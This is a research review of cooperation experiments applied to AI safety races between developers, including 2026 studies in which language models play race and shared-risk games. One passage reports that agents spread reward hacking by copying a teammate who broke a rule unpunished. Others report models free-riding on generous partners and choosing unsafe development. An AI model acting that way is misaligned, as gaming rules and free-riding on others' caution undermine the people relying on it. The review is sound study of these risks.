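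Two critical replies followed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment failed a different question, which asked whether a player's earnings-maximizing contribution depends on what the others give, which it does not. They also cited a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% answered a similar question wrongly after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, noted that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, and that the participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, answered that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

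Other evidence suggests that at least some of the matching is deliberate. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* reports that people gave just as much when experimenters told them that contributing nothing would earn them the most. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) changed the game's financial incentives and identified a quarter of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators, who matched others only when doing so made the group better off. Someone who copied others out of confusion would have no reason to stop when matching no longer helped the group. A quarter may therefore be a safer estimate than a half for the share of people who knowingly pay to reciprocate.

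### When one player contributes first

Varian's model of sequential contributions predicts that a visible first contribution cannot raise the total, but the average contribution table suggests that it could. Suppose the leader, meaning the player who gives first, adds 10 tokens, and three followers respond as they would to a change in the others' average. Each follower adds 4.25 tokens, so the total rises by 22.75. The leader loses a net 6 tokens on its own contribution and gains 5.1 from the followers' contributions, so it ends up 0.9 tokens worse off. Each follower gains 4.85.

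In this calculation, the leader therefore loses almost nothing by setting an example, and would gain if followers matched more than half of the increase. But the example benefits the followers much more than the leader, so each player would prefer someone else to lead.

Experiments with real leaders give mixed results. *When cooperation begets cooperation* summarizes work by Weber and Murnighan, who found that a player who contributes consistently leads others to contribute more, and more often. These players were not assigned to contribute consistently, so the group's cooperation may also partly explain their consistency, since it is easier to keep contributing when others do too.

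Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, found that having a leader contribute first raised total contributions when only the leader knew how valuable the project was, but made no difference when everyone knew. Followers apparently treated the leader's contribution as evidence of the project's value rather than as a kindness to repay. A developer that visibly gives up speed might likewise persuade rivals that the danger is real, if they think it has information they lack.

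In the test of Varian's model described earlier, having players contribute in sequence lowered total contributions in one version of the game. In the standard public goods game, a token earns the same return however much others have given, so a leader's contribution gives a selfish follower no new reason to hold back. Varian's model has diminishing returns, so the more the leader gives, the less the follower gains by adding to it. Even a follower that wants to reciprocate then has a financial reason to give less. If the first precautions against a shared AI risk achieve the most, experiments with constant returns will overstate how much a rival would match a developer's precautions.

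### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In the earlier exploitation example, the threat of retaliation can sustain mutual safety if the probability of another round is at least 0.675. Experiments suggest that people usually need a higher probability than that.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) analyzes combined data from many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. People cooperated more when the threat of retaliation could sustain cooperation, but cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for someone who seriously doubted that the other player would cooperate.

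The exploitation payoffs show how these doubts affect the choice. Suppose a developer must choose whether to start Safe and then copy its rival's last move, or always be Unsafe, and it thinks its rival will use one of the same two strategies.

| Probability of another round | Confidence needed that the rival will reciprocate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.675 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 71% |
| 0.81 | About 50% |
| 0.90 | 24% |
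| 0.95 | 12% |

At a continuation probability of 0.75, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but developers need a lot of trust in each other to reach it. At 0.90, even a fairly suspicious developer should start with Safe. Experiments suggest that reciprocity would be much more likely in the second case, so it depends heavily on whether developers expect the race to continue for many rounds.

According to the Hungarian paper's discussion of Dal Bó and Fréchette's work, people learn to cooperate at high rates after finding that others are willing to. Many settle on simple strategies, such as always defecting, copying the other player's last move, or cooperating until the first defection.

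*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added noise to players' choices. In the noisiest version, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. Players saw what the other had done but not what they had intended. Each game continued with probability 7/8 after each round, so it lasted eight rounds on average. Over eight rounds, two players who always try to cooperate have only a 12% chance of avoiding every accidental defection.

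People cooperated substantially more when cooperation could be an equilibrium than when it could not. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a single defection, and many also returned to cooperation after punishing. This supports the earlier argument that copying a rival's last move is too harsh when developers sometimes misread each other.

But a rival can exploit leniency. If a developer retaliates only after two Unsafe moves in a row, the rival can play Unsafe every other round without being punished. With the exploitation payoffs, the rival then averages 58.5 per round and the lenient developer averages 24, less than the 32 each would get if both played Unsafe. A developer should probably be lenient toward apparent lapses that could plausibly be accidental, but not toward a regular pattern of them.

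### From students to AI companies

Most of these experiments tested individuals, whereas AI developers are organizations. Groups can also cooperate conditionally, but perhaps less often than individuals. When 32 pairs of people filled in the contribution table jointly, 11 pairs cooperated conditionally, 6 gave nothing and 7 had the hump-shaped pattern. In a 2003 review, *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut and colleagues found that groups generally compete more than individuals do in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Company executives also have legal and financial obligations that a pair of students does not.

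The heads of AI companies know who their rivals are, but this may not help them cooperate. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* reports a field experiment in Namibia in which revealing who was in each group reduced cooperation, while individual contributions remained confidential. Knowing who the other players are is evidently different from knowing how much they contribute.

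In Fischbacher and Gächter's one-shot game, contributing ten tokens cost a student about two Swiss francs. A company deciding whether to delay a product worth billions might not pay the equivalent to act fairly. The students' contribution tables don't show how quickly willingness to match others' contributions would fall as the cost rises.

A more serious difference is that ordinary public goods games have no race. Suppose all four players give 10 tokens. A player who gives 9 instead gains 0.6 tokens. If there is also a prize of 100 tokens for whoever keeps the most, with ties broken at random, giving 9 raises that player's chance of winning from one in four to certainty. The expected gain from giving one token less is then 75.6 tokens. Most conditional cooperators give slightly less than others in the ordinary game, and that small gap would be enough to decide such a race. Even people who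 prefer to match others might stop doing so. Ordinary public goods experiments therefore provide much more evidence about reciprocity and free-riding than about exploitation.

Students in these games also knew exactly what others had contributed, but still adjusted their expectations slowly. In Fischbacher and Gächter's ten-round game, each extra token that the others gave in one round raised a student's expectation for the next by only about 0.4 tokens. Their formula implies that if the others permanently gave more, a student's expectation would rise by about 80% of the increase after three rounds. Slow adjustment was reasonable in groups that kept changing, and a developer facing the same rival every time might learn faster. But developers see each other's precautions late and only in part. If a round means one generation of AI models, a careful developer may have to stay careful for several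 generations before a rival expects it to remain so.

Finally, companies face competitive selection that students in experiments do not. If three players give 10 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends up with 32 tokens and the others with 22. An investor choosing among the four would back the free-rider, but one choosing between whole groups would prefer a group of full contributors, who get 32 tokens each, to a group of free-riders, who get 20. Rival AI developers are more like players in one group, so competition for money and staff may favor those that reciprocate least, unless customers, employees or regulators reward caution. The Hungarian survey also found that people with a strong need to win contributed less, and a race may well attract such people to run its companies. However, the relationship was weak, and all the personal characteristics the survey measured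 together explained only about 10% of the variation in contributions.

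## Experiments with people and language models in AI race games

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which reports an experiment in which people race for a prize and see how careful their rivals have been. It is probably the closest existing test of how people respond to a rival's visible caution.

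### How the race worked

Participants played online in random pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

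A Safe player earned 1 point in a round if the rival was also Safe and 0.6 if not. An Unsafe player earned 2.4 points if the rival was Safe and 2 if not. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had been Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Tied players also faced a risk, but losers faced none, regardless of how often they had been Unsafe.

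After each round, players saw both players' last choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so a careful rival was easy to recognize and tempting to exploit. Against a rival who plays Safe for nine rounds, a single Unsafe round is enough to win the prize by half a step. Even under the 90% maximum risk, that one round carries only a 10% risk, so the expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 from staying Safe.

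The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main regressions cover 338 people and their 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded, or preregistered, two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, and players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both maximums, and the gambles they had picked in an earlier task did not significantly predict how they raced.

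The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that behavior differed from their original model. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two treatments, but the difference was not significant once the regressions controlled for nationality and other characteristics. The lower risk may not be why they chose Unsafe more often, because this treatment also ran later and drew on different people. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment.

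### What predicted an Unsafe choice

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing these results. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. In the fullest regression, an Unsafe move by the rival has a coefficient of 0.61, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise be 50% likely to choose Unsafe becomes about 65% likely. (Strictly, this applies to a player who was Safe in the previous round and whose position in the race was average.)

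A simpler version of the regression, which averages over players' own last moves and positions, gives an odds ratio of about 2.3. Since players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, this implies that they tended to match their rivals, choosing Unsafe roughly 67% of the time after seeing an Unsafe move, but that they still chose it roughly 47% of the time after seeing a Safe one.

The effect of a player's position in the race depended on what both players had just chosen, so it was less simple than the paper's title suggests. If both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%, so the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe. But if a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step of lead raised the odds by about 19%. In the regression without these interactions, position had no significant effect. Players got ahead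 only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so a lead partly reflects a player's own habits.

Players who opened with Unsafe also chose it more often later. Their odds of doing so were about 24% higher in the fullest regression, though this result falls just short of statistical significance. All the predictors together explain only a small part of the variation in choices.

The preregistered analysis of attitudes to risk gives weaker evidence of reciprocity. It allows each pair to have its own general tendency to be Unsafe. The coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.28 (p = 0.057), which means that an Unsafe move by the rival raises the odds of an Unsafe move in response by about a third. Some pairs may be generally Unsafe because the two players copy each other, so this analysis could understate reciprocity.

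The first estimate could overstate how strongly players respond to their rivals, because a rival's last move may be a reply to the player's earlier conduct. If a habitually careless player provokes a rival into playing Unsafe and then carries on as before, the player's habit can appear in the regression as a response to the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their results as associations rather than effects.

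Their data might allow a cleaner test that compares players' second-round choices after the rival opens with Safe or Unsafe. This would remove the problem of earlier provocation, because pairing is random and neither player has seen anything in the first round. It would still combine two effects, because an Unsafe opening also puts the rival half a step further ahead than a Safe one would.

### How well the four-strategy model fits

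To interpret the results, the researchers used the evolutionary model described earlier, which has two unconditional strategies and two that copy the rival. They included the copying strategy that starts with Unsafe because many participants had started that way and then responded to their rivals.

With strong imitation, the model predicts far larger differences between treatments than people showed. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports predictions of 99% Unsafe under the 10% maximum, 98% under the 60% maximum and 2% under the 90% maximum. The figures for people were 64%, 56% and 56%.

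The model fits the data better when its players often choose strategies at random and hardly respond to payoffs. At the best-fitting setting, when a player compares itself with another who earns 50 points more, it copies that player's strategy only about 62% of the time. But if the four strategies were equally common, players would choose Unsafe half the time in a nine-round race, which is close to what people did. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

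The model's prediction for the highest risk also depends on the rule that losers cannot suffer a setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival plays Unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who also always plays Unsafe ties the race and expects 6.8 points after allowing for the setback. A player who opens with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. Losing protects this player from the setback, but it would not if a winner's carelessness could harm everybody.

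### What the human experiment leaves open

Every participant could see what their rival did, so the experiment shows how players' choices varied with what they saw, but not whether seeing it made the race safer or more dangerous.

An earlier experiment by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) did vary this kind of information, in tournaments where contestants chose how much risk to take. Contestants took significantly less risk when they got no feedback about the winner's decisions, and also when there were fewer contestants. The winner's last decision also strongly affected what the others did next. Winners may well be people whose gambles succeeded, so seeing their choices could make risk look more attractive than it is. An AI developer that mostly notices its successful rivals might misjudge risk in the same way.

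As in the repeated-race models, setbacks in the 2026 experiment were private, so players could not free-ride. Players may have exploited careful rivals, but the regressions cannot distinguish this from simply preferring the higher payoff of Unsafe in each round.

The prize in that experiment was small, and the players were not AI executives. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 role-playing games whose players often knew more about the field. In at least ten of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance. Teams represented governments and AI companies, and could keep some of their actions secret. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and deception was common even after agreements to slow down. These findings are based on the recollections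 of three facilitators who had helped design the game, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but they suggest that people who can hide their conduct may present themselves as more careful than they are.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) reports the same two-player race played by language models. Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, compared people with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. Before each choice, its prompt gave the round, the maximum risk, the state of the race and both players' last moves.

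To see what the choices depended on, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each group. Each model predicted a player's next choice from the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between the two players, the maximum risk and the round number. The table shows how much the predictions depended on the rival's last move. The last column gives their accuracy, with Safe and Unsafe choices weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%.

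| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move | Accuracy of predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 56% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 53% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 81% |

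GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move did little to predict its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, but the rival's last move had about as much weight in its choices as in theirs.

These weights are a poor measure of reciprocity. They don't show direction, so a model that does the opposite of its rival could also have a high weight. For people, the weight is a large share of a prediction that is barely better than guessing. Pham and colleagues point out that the weight for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. That model chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move mainly indicated which treatment they were in. Sonnet 5 also played only copies of itself, so its weight may be misleading too, though less so.

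Some models responded to the maximum risk much more than people did. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time, whatever the maximum.

People also varied far more than Claude Opus 5 did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. Claude Opus 5 used only two, each beginning with a round in which both players were Safe. A simulated industry run on copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the variety in how people play.

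It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. In further tests with identical rules, its rate of choosing Unsafe ranged from 0% to about 33% depending on the story used to present the game. Larger models may do much better, but the researchers did not test this.

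### Races with more than two models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompts, so these figures do not isolate the effect of having more rivals.

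Without any instructions about personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe less often when leading or tied for the lead (20% of the time) than when last (33%). When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading or tied and 50% when last. A likely reason is that players who often choose Unsafe tend to take the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. The study did not assign positions at random or measure how the models responded to one careful rival among several.

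### Models facing a shared risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested language models in a game with a shared risk but no race. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, everyone may lose whatever they have kept. An equal share is 20 units per player.

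In one part of the study, each model played alongside five scripted partners that followed fixed rules. Because the researchers controlled the partners' behavior, differences between these conditions were caused by that behavior. The table gives the average total contribution of three models, in units.

| Model | Partners give nothing | Copies of itself | Partners give the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
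| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | About 20 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | About 20 | 10.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | About 21 | 15.3 |

All three models gave less when playing with very generous partners than when playing with copies of themselves, which counts as free-riding here. The five generous partners could reach the target without the model's contribution. The models also gave less when their partners gave nothing and the target was out of reach. Giving less in both cases resembles the hump-shaped pattern that some people show in public goods games.

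The other two models, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, gave 20 units or more in both scripted conditions, much of it after the outcome was settled. Four of the five models gave about as much when the chance of disaster was 10% as when it was 90%. Free-riding by these models therefore seems to depend on whether their contributions are still needed to reach the target, and hardly at all on how likely disaster is if the target is missed.

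### Evidence about firms and evidence about agents

The choices of language models are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave, largely because a short instruction can change those choices so much. In the two-player race, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company's conduct also depends on investors, employees and regulators, none of which were included in the prompts.

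Studies of international conflict give similar reasons for caution. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a comparison in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) found that letting models exchange public messages reduced the share of games ending in conflict from 65% to 42.5%. He presents the experiments as a way to explore theories and does not claim that states would behave the same way.

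The models' behavior matters directly if companies ask AI agents for advice about a rival, or let agents make decisions in such a contest. A company that told its agent to be bold could then be making a safety decision without realizing it. If both companies used the same model, their agents might make the same mistake at the same time, as copies of Qwen3-235B did in the shared-risk game. The copies usually stopped contributing in the last round, and nearly every group missed the target.

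Agents can also learn bad conduct from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), most agents that saw a teammate get away with breaking a rule then broke it themselves, while very few did so after seeing only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. These agents were teammates rather than rivals, but the experiment shows that researchers can randomly vary what agents see, which neither race study did.

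### An experiment that would separate the three responses

A better experiment would randomly vary whether players can see their rival's safety level and whether a disaster harms only the careless player or both players. It could keep most of the existing race but would need several changes.

Even if the rival's choices were hidden, a player could infer them from the rival's progress. In the existing race, a player who has moved 7 steps in six rounds must have chosen Unsafe exactly twice. The researchers could add a random number of steps to each player's progress in every treatment, so that players could see who was ahead but not work out how careful the other had been. The screen would also have to hide the rival's earnings and accumulated risk.

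Researchers should also randomize the rival's conduct. Each participant could race against the recorded moves of an earlier participant, whose payment would depend on the result. Researchers could then randomly assign each participant a careful or careless rival. A recorded rival cannot retaliate in the next round, so fear of retaliation would not explain why a participant stayed Safe.

The rule for shared risk has to make free-riding possible, as in the earlier game of chicken, where nearly all the danger comes from the second careless player. If each player's failures were independent, the experiment could fail to show free-riding that would occur under another rule.

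A third treatment would keep the shared risk but let Safe players move as fast as Unsafe ones. Safe players would still earn less in each round, so players would have a reason to free-ride but could not gain a lead by choosing Unsafe. The table shows how learning that a rival is Safe should change the number of Unsafe choices, compared with not knowing.

| Response | Private risk | Shared risk | Shared risk, equal speed |
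| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Free-riding | No change | More | More |
| Exploitation | More | More | No change |

Suppose half of all choices are Unsafe when players can't see each other's conduct, whether risk is private or shared. If seeing a careful rival reduces this to 40% under private risk but only to 48% under shared risk, the 8-point difference between the two drops is a sign of free-riding. Comparing these drops is more reliable than comparing overall rates, because people may be more careful under shared risk simply to avoid harming someone else.

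An average could still hide opposite responses, since some people may reciprocate a rival's caution while others exploit it. Each participant should therefore race against both a careful and a careless rival, in random order. Participants who cannot see their rival's safety level should also report what level they expect, because someone who already expects caution learns little from seeing it.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing one. Judging by how much participants varied in the 2026 data, detecting an 8-point difference of this kind with 80% probability would take roughly 280 people in each of the four main groups, or about 1,100 in total, plus more for the equal-speed treatment. Language models could play the same races against scripted rivals at much lower cost. This would show how AI agents respond when they can see that a rival is being cautious, though it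 might reveal little about firms.
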